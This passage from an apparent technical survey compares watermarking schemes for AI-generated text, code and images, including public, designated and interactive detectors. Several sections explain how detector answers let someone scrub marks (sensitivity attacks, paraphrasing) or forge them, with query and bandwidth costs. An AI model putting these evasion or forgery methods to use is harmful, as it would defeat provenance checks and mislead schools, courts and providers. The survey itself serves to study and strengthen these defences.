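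The software turns the identifier into 96 equations, each of which XORs three of the identifier's bits. If an equation uses bits 2, 11 and 30, and these are 1, 0 and 1, its answer is 0. Every token the model might write next gets a label made up of an equation number and a bit. The label depends on that token and the four before it. The sampler is more likely to choose a token if the bit in its label matches the answer to the equation in its label.

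To test a text, a verifier reads the labels, takes a majority vote on each equation, and compares the results with the registered identifiers. A 2,000-token text gives about 21 votes per equation, so the majority can be correct even if some votes are wrong. Changing a token affects only its own label and those of the next four tokens.

The prototype detected the watermark in all 30 unedited texts of 2,000 tokens, and in 29 of 30 after a tenth of the tokens were randomly replaced. In 500-token texts, randomly deleting a tenth of the tokens reduced the detection rate to 80%. The researchers did not test paraphrasing or measure text quality.

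The false-positive results don't fit the published detection rule. An unmarked text should agree with any identifier on about half the equations, so a 50% threshold should accept about half of unmarked texts and a 30% threshold nearly all of them. Yet at both thresholds the prototype rejected all 90 control texts, which were either unmarked or tested under the wrong settings. The prototype must have applied some other test as well. The paper's security theorem doesn't cover the default setting because it requires a threshold above 50%.

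DHMark also lacks the public check it requires, which would confirm a label from the public key alone. The prototype uses a placeholder for this step. Labels come from a Diffie-Hellman function with a secret exponent, essentially the function that VOW's service evaluates for its clients. Such a check would make the labels public, because there are only 192 possible labels and anyone could try them all for any token and see which tokens an identifier favours.

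Fu and colleagues acknowledge that an outsider could then write text carrying an identifier already in the registry. The signing key would control who can register identifiers, but not who can mark text with them. Keeping the labels secret would prevent this, but the verifier would have to get them, along with a proof, from the key owner, as in VOW.

A verifier must also know the "public context" of the text, which includes the prompt, the model and the sampling settings. Someone who finds a text online doesn't have this information, and publishing it could expose what the user asked. A provider could define the context more broadly, for example by model alone, but the verifier would have to compare each text with many more records. With a million records and 90 usable equations, the paper's bound requires about 88% agreement to keep false positives below one in 100,000. The experiments tested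 thresholds only up to 70%, where the detector already missed one of the 30 unedited texts.

### UPV: publishing a neural network as the detector

*An Unforgeable Publicly Verifiable Watermark for Large Language Models* (Liu, Pan and colleagues, 2023) introduced UPV, which uses neural networks instead of signatures. A small secret network takes five tokens at a time and classifies the last one as green or not. The language model then generates green tokens more often, as in any green-list scheme. The provider publishes a second network, which takes a whole text and outputs only whether it is watermarked.

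The provider trains the public network on random token sequences, which it labels by using the secret network to count the green tokens. Both networks share the layers that turn tokens into numbers. The public network missed 3.2% of marked texts from the LLaMA 7B model and flagged 0.4% of human-written news texts, but it was nearly useless without the shared layers.

UPV's protection against forgery assumes that attackers can't reconstruct the secret network from the published detector. The secret network can easily label texts for training the detector, but working backwards is harder because the detector gives only one answer per text and doesn't identify the green tokens. Liu and colleagues tried to train a copy of the secret network from the detector's answers. The attack became less accurate as the token window grew, until it did no better than guessing. Counting word frequencies worked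 only with small windows.

That is evidence that two particular attacks fail, but not a proof of security. An attacker who has the published network can also inspect its weights and calculate how its answer depends on each input, which gives far more information than the yes-or-no answers used to train the copy. A forger can also work without recovering the rule, by having another model suggest several continuations and keeping the one the detector scores highest.

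The argument that the watermark resists removal is even weaker. Liu and colleagues assume that an attacker has no access to the detector, because with access the attacker could easily remove the watermark through repeated attempts. But publishing the detector gives everyone access.

UPV works on short texts and, in Luan and colleagues' tests, scored about as well as VOW on mathematics and programming. But it flagged 1,748 of a million unmarked texts, about 175 times the one-in-100,000 rate, and its threshold doesn't correspond to any chosen error rate. Nothing guarantees that the published network matches the provider's marking procedure, so a dishonest provider could release a detector that misses some of its own texts.

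### Detectors that only chosen parties can run

A provider may want a few organisations to detect its mark without giving everyone a detector. In *Multi-Designated Detector Watermarking for Language Models*, Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2024) replace the ordinary signature with one that only selected verifiers can check. For example, an examination board and a press agency would each generate a key pair. The provider would use both public keys when marking a text, and each organisation could test the text with its own secret key. The text would look unmarked to everyone else.

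The chosen detectors don't need the provider's help and don't hold the key that inserts the mark. An honest detector can also rely on the other honest detectors getting the same result. But a detector cannot prove its result to outsiders, because the detectors can themselves produce texts that look just like marked ones. Huang and colleagues designed it this way so that users can deny having used the model. In an optional version, the provider can later prove that a text is its own. That helps a provider claiming copyright, but not a newspaper trying to show that a model wrote something when the model's provider won't cooperate.

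The scheme embeds the signature in the text by the same rejection sampling, so it also needs long, unedited passages. The optional proof of origin adds a further commitment to the signature, so it takes up more text. The provider must choose the detectors when it generates the text, so an organisation that joins later cannot test earlier text.

The watermark only changes which organisation ordinary content holders have to deal with. A company that isn't on the list must still show its report to an organisation that is, or run a two-party protocol with it.

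### TTP-Detect: recognising a mark by comparison

TTP-Detect, the keyless test from *Rethinking LLM Watermark Detection in Black-Box Settings*, works by comparing texts. The provider gives an auditor access to its model with a switch that turns the watermark on or off. The auditor first collects pairs of marked and unmarked texts and trains a smaller language model, the proxy, to tell them apart. To test a text, the auditor then proceeds as follows:

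1. It sends the first 50 tokens to the provider as a prompt and requests 16 marked and 16 unmarked continuations.
2. The proxy turns the suspect text and all the continuations into lists of numbers.
3. Three tests measure whether the suspect text lies closer to the marked or the unmarked group. A fourth compares how predictable each text is to another language model.
4. A simple statistical model combines the four results into one score, which the auditor compares with a threshold set on unmarked texts.

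Generating the comparison texts took about six seconds, and the auditor's computation took less than two. The table shows the accuracy for texts from Llama 3.1 8B. The auditor had trained the proxy on news-like text, so the second column better indicates the accuracy on unfamiliar material.

| Watermark | News-like text: found / false alarms | Other text: found / false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Green list | 98.0% / 2.0% | 98.0% / 5.0% |
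| One fixed green list | 100% / 1.0% | 100% / 0% |
| SynthID-Text | 86.5% / 7.0% | 87.5% / 21.5% |
| Unbiased | 87.0% / 15.5% | 79.5% / 22.5% |

The method works best on watermarks that visibly distort the model's word choice. SynthID-Text and Unbiased avoid such distortion, which leaves the method less to detect. This is a serious drawback because SynthID-Text is widely used. All the rates are multiples of half a percentage point, which suggests about 200 texts per group, far too few to establish an error rate of one in 100,000.

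The method also cannot show that a text was watermarked with a particular provider's key. It tests whether the text resembles the provider's watermarked output more than its unwatermarked output, and a text by a person or another company's model may resemble neither. The auditor also has to trust that the switch controls the same watermark the public receives. A provider could avoid detection by using a different watermark for the auditor, and the method would not reveal this. The provider also sees the opening of every text being tested.

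TTP-Detect could still help a regulator screen texts when a provider refuses to run a detection service but agrees to supply samples. A positive result would justify asking the provider for a test with the real key.

### The missing component for images

*On the Difficulty of Constructing a Robust and Publicly-Detectable Watermark* (Fairoze, Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues, February 2025) showed that an image watermark could in theory be robust, unforgeable and publicly detectable, but that nobody could yet build one. The paper begins with a simple scheme that is not robust. Each colour value in a picture is a number from 0 to 255. The software halves every value, rounds down and signs the result, then stores the signature in the last bits of the original values. If a value is 201 and the next signature bit is 0, the value becomes 200. Half of either number rounds down to 100, so the signature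 still matches, and nobody can see the difference. But compressing the picture changes the last bits and destroys the signature.

The robust version needs two more components. One is a watermark that can hide a string of bits in a finished picture and recover it after ordinary changes such as compression. The other is a robust embedding, a short numerical summary that stays nearly the same when someone compresses or resizes a picture but differs between pictures that look different. The provider signs the summary and hides it in the picture along with the signature. A verifier extracts both, checks the signature, calculates a new summary from the picture and compares it with the signed one.

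Fairoze and colleagues prove that this scheme works if all its components do. The missing component is an embedding that resists deliberate collisions. With the embedding models available at the time, an attacker could alter one picture slightly until its summary matched a completely different picture's. A forger could therefore extract the summary and signature from a genuine marked picture, adjust another picture to match the summary, and hide the copied data in it. The signature would be valid even though the provider had never seen the forged picture.

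Better-performing vision models tended to resist these attacks somewhat more, though the correlation was weak. The researchers hope that models with more human-like vision will eventually solve the problem. Even then, their definition of robustness would cover only accidental changes, such as a website compressing an upload, and not deliberate attempts to remove the mark.

### When a secret key is still the better choice

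A confidential 200-token memo is too short to hold a signature, and UPV's error rate is too high to support a serious accusation. An interactive protocol for a secret-key watermark can test the memo at a chosen false-positive rate without showing it to the provider. This approach also suits longer texts that people have lightly edited, because green-list evidence accumulates across the text and a few changed words only weaken it.

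A secret key also makes sense when people have a strong motive to remove or forge the mark, because anyone can run a public detector on their own computer as many times as they like. An interactive service can at least limit the number of queries, even if their contents stay hidden from it.

A hidden signature is better suited to long documents that circulate unedited, such as reports and articles, especially if the provider might stop answering queries. The holder can test the document offline, so the provider doesn't learn that a test took place. But if the original file is available, an ordinary signature attached to it serves the same purpose without affecting the wording, so the hidden signature is worth its drawbacks only when people copy the exact words without the file.

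## Scrubbing a watermark with the help of the detector's answers

Keeping the key secret is supposed to stop people from privately testing altered copies of a text until one passes as unmarked, but a private detection protocol partly brings this problem back. A secure protocol is only as safe as the ideal functionality it imitates, which answers every query. So however well the protocol hides the key, a content holder who can run it without limit has a detector oracle, an interface that answers detection queries on any content they choose.

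To state the limit precisely, let k be the key and f the detector. Suppose the holder tests q pieces of content, y₁ to y_q, and chooses each one after seeing the earlier answers. If the protocol is secure over repeated runs, a simulator can reproduce everything the holder saw from

y₁, …, y_q and f(k, y₁), …, f(k, y_q)

alone. Any attack through the protocol would work just as well on a sealed box that takes in content and lights a lamp for yes. The security proof rules out every leak except the lamp. How much the lamp gives away depends on f, and the proof makes no claim about that.

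A garbled-circuit detector is in one respect more useful to an attacker than a detection portal, which accepts only real files. The holder prepares the circuit's input, so a dishonest holder can enter token combinations that no text contains, or a set of signs that no picture would produce, and change exactly one combination or sign between queries.

### What answers near the threshold reveal

Researchers studied this problem long before generative AI, when they expected watermark detectors to be built into consumer devices. Mansour and Tewfik, in *Secure Detection of Public Watermarks with Fractal Decision Boundaries*, give the example of a DVD player that checks a film for a watermark before deciding whether to play it. The player's owner can't see the secret inside but can test as many films as they like. Linnartz and van Dijk (1998), in *Analysis of the Sensitivity Attack against Electronic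 Watermarks in Images*, treated such a detector as an oracle that reveals up to one bit about the watermark per experiment. Kalker, Linnartz and van Dijk (1998), in *Watermark estimation through detector analysis*, asked whether someone could deduce the secret from the detector's behaviour, and how much work it would take.

The sensitivity attack uses a detector's yes-or-no answers to learn about the secret watermark. It works on detectors based on correlation, such as the one in Adelsbach and Sadeghi's proofs, which compare Σ Dᵢwᵢ with a threshold, where the Dᵢ are the picture's components and the wᵢ are those of the watermark. If a picture scores far above the threshold, a small change doesn't affect the answer. But if it scores almost exactly at the threshold, raising Dᵢ slightly tips the answer towards yes when wᵢ is positive and towards no when wᵢ is negative, so the attacker learns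 the sign of wᵢ.

The pictures that score exactly at the threshold form a flat surface, the detector's boundary. Mansour and Tewfik point out that in a space with N components, N distinct points are enough to determine this surface. For a correlation detector, knowing the surface amounts to knowing the watermark. An attacker who knows it can calculate the smallest change that moves a marked picture across the boundary, and so remove the mark with as little damage as possible.

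The work therefore grows roughly in proportion to the number of components. *New sensitivity analysis attack* (El Choubassi and Moulin, 2005) describes an attack that needs at most n + 1 operations for a signal with n components. One operation can take several queries, because the attacker first has to locate the threshold. Each yes-or-no answer can halve the range that contains the threshold, so ten answers can narrow it to about a thousandth of its original width.

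The key in basic Gaussian Shading is a fixed pattern of 16,384 signs. Each answer reveals at most one bit, so recovering the whole pattern with certainty takes at least 16,384 queries. A holder who enters the signs directly would not need many more. At 1.3 megabytes per query, the garbled circuits would total about 21 gigabytes, which would take about half an hour to transfer at 100 megabits per second. The pattern is the same in every picture, so the holder could then remove the mark from all of them. A more efficient protocol would speed up honest tests and this attack by the same factor.

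### Boundaries that are harder to map

The linear growth depends on the boundary being flat, and researchers have tried to change its shape. Linnartz and van Dijk let the detector answer at random in a band around the threshold, with yes becoming more likely as the score rises. This reduces the leak by orders of magnitude, but Mansour and Tewfik note that the number of queries still grows only linearly with the size of the signal. Detectors that multiply pairs of components together have curved boundaries. For a signal with N components, determining such a boundary takes at least N² points, or about 270 million when N is 16,384.

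Mansour and Tewfik propose replacing the smooth boundary with a jagged fractal curve that no short formula describes, so that an attacker can no longer calculate the smallest change that evades detection. They acknowledge that an attacker can still alter individual marked copies until the detector misses them. The curve therefore limits the quality of the attacker's result more than it protects the watermark.

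A designer can also choose how the detector responds to each component. El Choubassi and Moulin, in *Joint Detection-Estimation Games for Sensitivity Analysis Attacks*, analysed a family of detectors that add up terms of the form

|Dᵢ|^μ − |Dᵢ − wᵢ|^μ,

leaving out a constant factor. With μ = 2, each term equals 2Dᵢwᵢ − wᵢ², which is ordinary correlation apart from a constant. The influence of wᵢ then grows with Dᵢ, so an attacker can measure wᵢ more accurately by entering larger values. With μ below 1, the influence of wᵢ shrinks as Dᵢ becomes large, and exaggerated inputs no longer help.

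This protection makes the detector somewhat less accurate. In El Choubassi and Moulin's example, μ = 0.6 matches the statistics of the pictures, and a detector with this setting makes the fewest errors. With μ = 0.8, errors fall about 6% more slowly as pictures get larger. But the information the attacker gets from each measurement drops from 3,183 to about 412 on the paper's scale, so the attacker needs nearly eight times as many measurements for the same accuracy. This trade-off favors the designer, but it only multiplies the number of queries by a fixed factor, so an attacker with unlimited access will still reach that accuracy.

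### Why zero knowledge does not help

Zero-knowledge detectors hide the watermark and every intermediate value of the computation. Troncoso-Pastoriza and Pérez-González pointed out in *Zero-knowledge watermark detector robust to sensitivity attacks* (2006) that the zero-knowledge detectors of the time all relied on linear correlation and were therefore open to sensitivity attacks. Zero knowledge doesn't prevent these attacks because they need only the detector's decision, which the proof is meant to reveal. The same reasoning applies to a garbled circuit.

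Troncoso-Pastoriza and Pérez-González therefore used a zero-knowledge protocol to conceal the keys and a different detection rule to make the answers less useful to an attacker. They took the rule from the family that El Choubassi and Moulin analysed, and devised new zero-knowledge proofs for the absolute values and square roots it requires. *Efficient Zero-Knowledge Watermark Detection with Improved Robustness to Sensitivity Attacks* (Troncoso-Pastoriza and Pérez-González, 2008) added a version for watermarks whose components take only two values, which keeps communication to a minimum. Their experiments confirmed that the new detector resisted sensitivity attacks better than correlation did.

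Pérez-González's other work from the same period suggests that better resistance is a matter of degree. *The blind Newton sensitivity attack* (Comesaña, Pérez-Freire and Pérez-González, 2006) presents an attack that needs only the detector's yes-or-no output, without knowledge of the detection rule or its settings. The paper describes the attack as suitable for most known watermarking methods, and for forging marks as well as removing them. Keeping the algorithm secret along with the key would therefore not solve the problem either.

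### Language models and computer code

A green-list detector also adds up many small contributions and compares the sum with a threshold, so the old attacks apply to it too. According to Luan and colleagues, Pang and co-authors removed and forged watermarks in language-model text by using the detectors' overall scores, and explicitly linked their attack to the earlier work on images.

One advantage of green lists over a fixed pattern is that what an attacker learns about one text is of little use for the next, unless the two share many combinations of context and token. The attacker therefore has to repeat the attack for each text, but this takes little time. Finding the colours of 200 tokens takes about 6.6 gigabytes of data, or nine minutes at 100 megabits per second, with a garbled detector that answers only yes or no, while VOW reveals them all in a single test.

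The holder then knows which words carry the mark, but still has to query each possible replacement. A simpler approach is to rewrite the text and use the detector to check whether it needs more work. Even this removes some of the uncertainty that a scrubber without detector access faces.

*Multi-Channel Spread-Spectrum Code Watermarking*, from July 2026, calls this the "detection dilemma". The paper presents a way to watermark finished computer code through the style of variable names and choices between equivalent expressions, such as a < b and b > a. A secret key assigns each of these places to a bit of a 24-bit model identifier, and a vote among a bit's places decides its value. The watermark is robust to changes made blindly. The detector recovered the identifier with 97.6% accuracy after eight variables were renamed, and 94.1% after random changes to a tenth of the places.

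An attacker who can query the detector after each change is in a much better position than one who cannot. A typical file has between 10 and 30 places that an attacker could change, and the number of queries needed grows only in proportion to that number. At the paper's detection time of about 40 milliseconds per key, 30 queries take little more than a second. The paper points out that the detector's answers help the attacker even if the key stays hidden. It says this of RoSeMary, the code watermark with zero-knowledge verification, and Troncoso-Pastoriza and Pérez-González said the same of the image detectors of their day. The paper also notes that one earlier security proof for text watermarks covers only attackers who make their changes without querying the detector. Such a proof, though valid, no longer applies once the provider opens a detection service.

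The paper proposes that the provider run the detector, so that users cannot query it on their own machines. This helps only if the provider controls who can query it and how often. If schools, employers and courts can submit code, someone else could do so by claiming to be one of them.

### Image watermarks under four levels of access

How much the answers help also depends on the type of watermark. In *Do Modern Post-Hoc Watermarking Methods Beat Broken-Arrows?*, Gesny and Giboulot (2026) measured this for three watermarks that software adds to finished pictures. Videoseal and TrustMark are recent schemes that use neural networks. Broken-Arrows dates from 2008 and uses a secret key to choose directions among 60,492 coefficients of the picture. The researchers marked 200 photographs with each scheme at equal strength, set every detector to a false-positive rate of one in a million, and tried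 to erase the marks with four levels of access.

The table gives the typical change per pixel value on a scale from 0 to 255, converted from the paper's decibel figures. "Typical" here means the root mean square, which gives large changes extra weight. The watermarks themselves changed the pictures by about 2 levels on this scale.

| What the attacker has | Change needed to erase the mark |
|---|---|
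| The whole detector, and for Broken-Arrows also the key | About 0.25 levels for the neural schemes, 2.5 for Broken-Arrows |
| 2,000 yes-or-no answers | More than five times as large for Broken-Arrows as for the neural schemes |
| A substitute for the detector, such as a model that rates pictures | Broken-Arrows held out best against changes below about 4.5 levels, Videoseal against larger ones |
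| No feedback at all | At least 8 levels for all three schemes |

The second row describes a content holder with access to private detection. Without feedback, an attacker has to damage the picture considerably, for example with JPEG compression at a quality setting of 5, which leaves obvious blocks. All three watermarks are robust in this sense, so a provider that tested only for such damage would see little reason to prefer one. With 2,000 answers from the detector, the neural schemes are much less robust than the third. Gesny and Giboulot suspect that the shape of a neural detector's boundary makes it easier to find a nearby point where the detector fails. The same weakness lets tiny changes mislead other image classifiers.

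Broken-Arrows did better in this test partly because the attacker was limited to 2,000 queries. Its secret direction lies among more than 60,000 coefficients, so a full sensitivity attack would need at least 30 times as many queries. As the first row shows, even an attacker who knew everything, including the key, would have to change the picture by about 2.5 levels, slightly more than the watermark itself did. More queries would bring the attacker closer to this minimum, a change that few people would notice.

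The comparison leaves out cropping and rotation, which providers handle with additional techniques. Also, the neural schemes were designed to carry long messages rather than to give a yes-or-no answer. Neither point affects the main difference in the second row, because the attacker there chooses the changes freely.

For now, a private protocol for a neural detector would be slow enough to hinder the attacker. If one run took as much data as PrivMark's embedding model, 2.3 gigabytes, then 2,000 runs would take 4.6 terabytes. But this obstacle would disappear as protocols became more efficient, so a provider could not rely on it as it relies on the secrecy of its key.

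### Scrubbing that needs no queries

Many people who scrub watermarks from text will never use the detector, because paraphrasing the text with a language model is easier. Luan and colleagues had two models, GPT-3.5 Turbo and the much newer GPT-5.6 Luna, paraphrase watermarked answers to general questions. They set the detector to a nominal false-positive rate of 1%, a thousand times the rate used elsewhere in their paper. For a text with 200 scored tokens, this lowers the threshold from 131 green tokens to 117. VOW's detector still found the watermark in fewer than 10% of the paraphrased texts, whichever model paraphrased them and however many context tokens the scheme used. None of the other schemes they tested remained reliably detectable either.

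Replacing individual words weakened detection much less. When the researchers swapped 30% of the eligible words for synonyms, VOW in its default setting, the older green-list schemes and UPV (which has a public neural detector) all still recognised more than 85% of sufficiently long watermarked texts.

A short calculation explains the difference. With VOW's default of two context tokens, a token's colour survives only if all three tokens stay in place. Take a text with 160 green tokens out of 200, and let s be the share of colours that survive. The others are green half the time, so the expected count is

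100 + 60s.

The looser threshold of 117 requires s to be at least 0.28. If each token stays in place with the same probability, independently of the others, that probability must be at least 66%, because 0.66³ is about 0.28. The stricter threshold of 131 requires about 80%. A paraphrase that also reorders sentences leaves far less than this intact. With one context token instead of two, 53% would be enough for the looser threshold, and with four it would take 78%. Luan and colleagues also found in their tests that more of the signal survived when the context was shorter.

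A common measure of robustness can hide the problem. It is the probability that a randomly chosen marked text scores higher than a randomly chosen unmarked one, and it can be well above one half even when hardly any marked text reaches the threshold. Luan and colleagues therefore also reported how many marked texts the detector caught at a fixed false-positive rate, which is what a school or newspaper needs to know.

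There are versions of this attack for code and pictures. *Multi-Channel Spread-Spectrum Code Watermarking* proves that no watermark based on the syntax of finished code can survive if another model rewrites the program from its meaning. In Gesny and Giboulot's tests, passing a picture through a diffusion model worked equally well against all three watermarks, but it visibly changed the pictures.

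### A secret key and a robust mark

Key secrecy and robustness are separate properties. Key secrecy means that nobody learns more about the key than the detector's answers reveal, while robustness means that nobody can remove the mark without spoiling the content. Paraphrasing a text removes its mark even if the person doing it knows nothing about the key. When Gesny and Giboulot gave the attacker the key to Broken-Arrows, erasing the mark still took a change ten times as large as it did for the neural schemes.

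Two-party computation protects only the first property and cannot make up for a lack of the second. Suppose y′ is a paraphrase of a marked text y, and the detector no longer finds the mark in y′, so f(k, y′) = no. The ideal functionality then outputs no, so a correct protocol must too. The only remedy is to change f, which usually means changing the watermark, because f has to match the way the provider inserts the mark.

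PostMark, the scheme behind PrivMark, survived paraphrasing far better than green lists did, but it raised frequent false alarms and requires running a neural network inside the encrypted computation. A watermark that depends on meaning rather than exact wording needs a detector that can process meaning, which takes a lot of computation to do privately.

Verifiable detection can help a scrubber. Someone who has paraphrased a chatbot's essay can run VOW on the result and obtain a transcript with a valid proof that the text tests negative. The transcript will pass every check a reviewer makes, because the protocol ran correctly on the text it received. Luan and colleagues warn that a negative result after heavy rewriting is little evidence of whether the original was watermarked. A reviewer who sees only the final text cannot tell how much it was rewritten.

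## Forging a watermark without knowing the key

Scrubbing makes a marked text test negative, but a negative result proves little anyway. Forgery produces a positive result, which people are likely to act on. A publisher may withdraw a genuine document, or a court may blame a provider for a text its model never wrote. Wang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Reject and Report*, add that once forgery is possible, a genuine mark no longer proves where an image came from. A provider whose model did produce something harmful can then claim that somebody forged the mark.

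How much forgery matters depends on how the detector is used. Some developers look for their own watermark in scraped web pages to avoid training a model on its own output, and they lose little if they discard a few human texts by mistake. A student who hands in an essay wants it to test negative, so has no reason to forge a watermark. Forgery is most dangerous when someone gains from a positive result and can choose the text being tested.

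### Unforgeability as a game

The false-positive rates given so far describe a property called soundness: a text written without any access to the key will almost never pass. Someone who has seen marked text, or an answer from the detector, no longer fits that description. Lin, Shahabi and Song (2026), in *Unforgeable Watermarks for Language Models via Robust Signatures*, therefore define a stronger property, unforgeability. It can be put as a game between a referee and an attacker:

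1. The referee generates the keys.
2. The attacker sends prompts and receives marked responses, as many as it likes.
3. The attacker submits texts of its choice to the detector and learns the answers.
4. The attacker outputs a text. It wins if the detector accepts this text although no passage of a set length in it is close to any response the attacker received.

A watermark is unforgeable if every efficient attacker has only a negligible chance of winning. For a watermark with a public detection key, the attacker gets that key instead of the answers in step 3.

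Many papers use a weaker game without step 3. *Mitigating Watermark Forgery in Generative Models via Randomized Key Selection* (2025) defines unforgeability for an attacker who sees marked outputs but has no access to a detector. Forgery is hard to prevent even in this game, because marked outputs reveal which words the model favours. In *StealthInk* (2025), a second language model learned to imitate marked text without the key or any answers from the detector. The detector accepted 29% of the forgeries of the paper's own watermark when its false-positive rate was set below 10%, and about 70% and 98% of the forgeries of two older watermarks at a different setting. A detector that allows one false positive in 100,000 would accept fewer forgeries.

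One defence is to switch at random between several keys. *Could LLM Watermark Detection be Public?* (2026) explains that a genuine text matches only one key, whereas a forgery learned from outputs watermarked with different keys tends to match several.

Keeping the key secret is necessary but not sufficient to prevent forgery. Anyone who has the key wins the game at once, but the attacker in the game never has it and can still win.

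### What VOW's answers give away

VOW shows the content holder every colour, and Luan and colleagues measured how much this helps a forger. They had a small language model write answers to everyday questions. The software that chose its words had no access to the key but could learn colours through the detection protocol. Each text had 300 scored combinations, and the detector's nominal false-positive rate of one in 100,000 corresponds to a threshold of 188 green combinations.

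All 1,000 texts passed. On average, 74.9% of their combinations (about 225 of 300) were green. In a control run where the software had access to the colours but could not act on them, 49.4% were green and no text passed.

The researchers repeated the test on two older green-list schemes, assuming a detector that also reveals individual colours.

| Scheme | Forged texts accepted | Evaluations per scored combination |
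|---|---|---|
| VOW | 100% | 1.50 |
| LeftHash | 100% | 1.75 |
| SelfHash | 90.2% | 1.77 |

For VOW, this comes to about 450 evaluations per text. With a separate proof for each answer, the evaluations use about 58 kilobytes of traffic, three times as much as one honest test of the same text. The forgeries were also fairly fluent, with a perplexity of 5.73, compared with 5.25 for ordinary marked texts.

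This forgery doesn't violate VOW's security guarantees, because the key stays secret and every answer is correct. The forger can then run an ordinary test on the finished text and get a transcript that passes all of a reviewer's checks.

The software in the experiment could choose its wording as it went along, so the result is weaker evidence about whether a mark can be forged on a fixed text, such as a rival's published statement, where every changed word is visible.

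### How much a single yes or no reveals

A garbled detector that returns only yes or no gives away much less. Consider a forger who has never seen a marked text and submits unmarked ones with 200 scored tokens. Over the random choice of key, each of them passes with a probability of 6.9 in a million. Until the first yes, every answer is no, so the answers cannot guide the forger, who might as well have written the whole list of texts in advance. After q queries and one last untested attempt, the chance of having found a text that passes is therefore at most

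(q + 1) × 0.0000069.

An even chance takes at least 72,000 queries. At 33 megabytes per garbled circuit, that is 2.4 terabytes of traffic.

Information theory explains why these answers are so unhelpful. An answer that comes out as yes with probability p reveals at most

h(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

bits about the key on average. For p = 0.0000069, this is about 0.00013 bits, so the forger needs some 7,800 such answers to learn a single bit. The formula reaches its maximum of one bit when yes and no are equally likely. No set of q answers can reveal more than q bits, however cleverly the forger chooses the queries.

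The bound on the number of queries fails once the forger has a marked text, which any customer of the provider can get, because the forger no longer has to search for a text that passes. Starting from the marked text, the forger can work close to the detection threshold, as in the sensitivity attacks on image watermarks, and learn nearly a full bit from each answer, which is enough for one colour. Luan and colleagues note that a detector that reports only totals is still vulnerable to their forgery if the forger can learn the colour of one combination by comparing two answers.

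With a green fraction of one half, each new colour carries one bit of information, so learning the 450 colours used for a forged text in the VOW experiment would take at least 450 yes-or-no answers. Each answer requires a garbled circuit, which is about 49 megabytes for 300 tokens. The total is at least 22 gigabytes, which would take about half an hour to transfer at 100 megabits per second and would not be much of an obstacle to someone trying to frame a company.

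### Why a robust mark is easier to abuse

A forger may not need the detector, because a marked text can still pass after a few edits. If each token's colour depends on that token and the two before it, replacing one token changes at most three colours. In a marked text with 160 green tokens out of 200, nine replacements therefore remove at most 27 green tokens, which leaves at least 133, still above the threshold of 131. Nine well-chosen replacements can reverse a medical recommendation or put a different person's name into an accusation, and the provider will appear to have produced the altered version.

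The watermark is designed to survive edits, and the detector counts token colours regardless of meaning, so correcting a typo and deleting the word "not" have much the same effect on its result.

*Mitigating Watermark Forgery* counts any text that passes detection as a forgery if the marked model did not produce it. Read literally, this includes a marked text with one corrected typo, so no watermark that survives edits can meet this strict definition of unforgeability.

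Ordinary digital signatures, and the text watermarks built on them, trade robustness for resistance to forgery. *Ideal Attribution and Faithful Watermarks for Language Models* (2025) proves that a signature hidden with a pseudorandom code is unforgeable, but the combination is less robust than the code alone because the signed part must remain intact.

Another option is to use two marks with separate keys, one robust and one fragile. *Could LLM Watermark Detection be Public?* describes a 2026 scheme that does this. If the robust mark is present and the fragile one is damaged, the model probably generated the text and somebody later edited it, though the reader can't tell which words changed.

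### A signature that tolerates small changes

Lin and colleagues resolve the conflict between robustness and unforgeability by deciding in advance how much change is acceptable. In their definition, a text should pass if and only if it is close to something the marked model wrote. The "if" is robustness and the "only if" is unforgeability. In their concrete schemes, two blocks of text count as close if they differ in at most a fixed share of their bits.

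The scheme needs a signature that stays valid for every text close to the signed one. Lin and colleagues build it from an ordinary signature and a property-preserving hash, a short summary from which anyone can tell whether two texts are close. A simplified version for seven-bit blocks shows how such a hash can work. The block 1011000, for example, has 1s in positions 1, 3 and 4, and the XOR of these numbers in binary is 001 ⊕ 011 ⊕ 100 = 110, or 6. The summary consists of this 6 and an ordinary hash of the block.

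Now suppose somebody changes the fifth bit. The 1s are then in positions 1, 3, 4 and 5, whose XOR is 3. The verifier XORs this with the original 6 and gets 5, the position of the changed bit. Flipping it back restores the original block, which the verifier confirms with the ordinary hash. If somebody changes bits 5 and 6 instead, the same calculation gives 3. Flipping bit 3 doesn't restore the original, so the hash doesn't match and the verifier rejects the block. Practical versions use stronger error-correcting codes that can locate many changed bits.

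The watermark chains these signatures through the text:

1. The model writes a first block in the usual way.
2. The software computes the block's summary, signs it, and hides both the summary and the signature in the wording of the second block.
3. It hides the summary and signature of the second block in the third, and so on.
4. A verifier extracts the hidden data from each block, checks the signature, and uses the summary to test whether the preceding block is close to the one that was signed.

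Lin and colleagues prove that any successful forger must either hide a new signature, which requires breaking the ordinary signature scheme, or reuse a genuine signature with a text far from the original, which requires finding two distant texts that the hash treats as close. The proof holds even if the forger can query the detector freely, so it also covers a content holder who uses a private detection protocol. The usual false-positive rates for green lists do not cover that case.

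The verifier can also recover the original wording, as in the seven-bit example. Lin and colleagues call this recoverability. It largely solves the problem of the nine replaced words, because a reader can compare the disputed text with what the model wrote and see that somebody swapped the name.

### Assumptions and gaps

The signature part makes two standard assumptions, that the digital signature is secure and that nobody can find two inputs for which the hash function gives the same output. Hiding the signature in the text requires further assumptions. The secret-key version uses a pseudorandom code whose security depends on learning parity with noise being very hard, while the public-key version treats a hash as a random function. Both versions also need a model that has many plausible ways to continue the text. Otherwise, the software may fail to hide the signature, in which case the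 genuine text will test negative. The guarantee against forgery does not depend on this condition.

The entropy condition for the secret-key version is too strong as printed. It requires each block of n bits to contain at least 4√(½ − ε) × n bits of entropy, where ε is below one quarter. The square root is then more than one half, so each block would need more than 2n bits of entropy, when it can contain at most n. The general construction is unaffected, but this result covers no real model unless a sharper analysis can relax the condition.

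The public-key version avoids that condition but tolerates few edits. The share of bits that can change shrinks towards zero as blocks get longer, and the first bits of each block must stay intact.

In both versions, closeness means that bits match position by position. Inserting one word shifts everything after it, so a lightly edited text can look completely different to the verifier. The last block has weaker protection because its signature would go in the next block, which doesn't exist. The proof guarantees only that all the blocks before it are close to genuine output. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that their measure of distance misses many realistic edits, and they expect a version that handles insertions and deletions to be achievable. The paper is theoretical and includes no experiments, so it doesn't establish how long a marked text would have to be, but a 200-token memo is too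 short because every block must fit a summary and a signature.

### Copied marks in images

In their survey, Cao and colleagues list seven published attacks that forge image watermarks and the access each one requires. None of them queries the detector. They rely on examples of marked images, usually with a substitute for the provider's model, and one needs only a single marked image. Some produce a new picture that carries the mark, while others add the mark to an existing photograph with changes that are hard to see.

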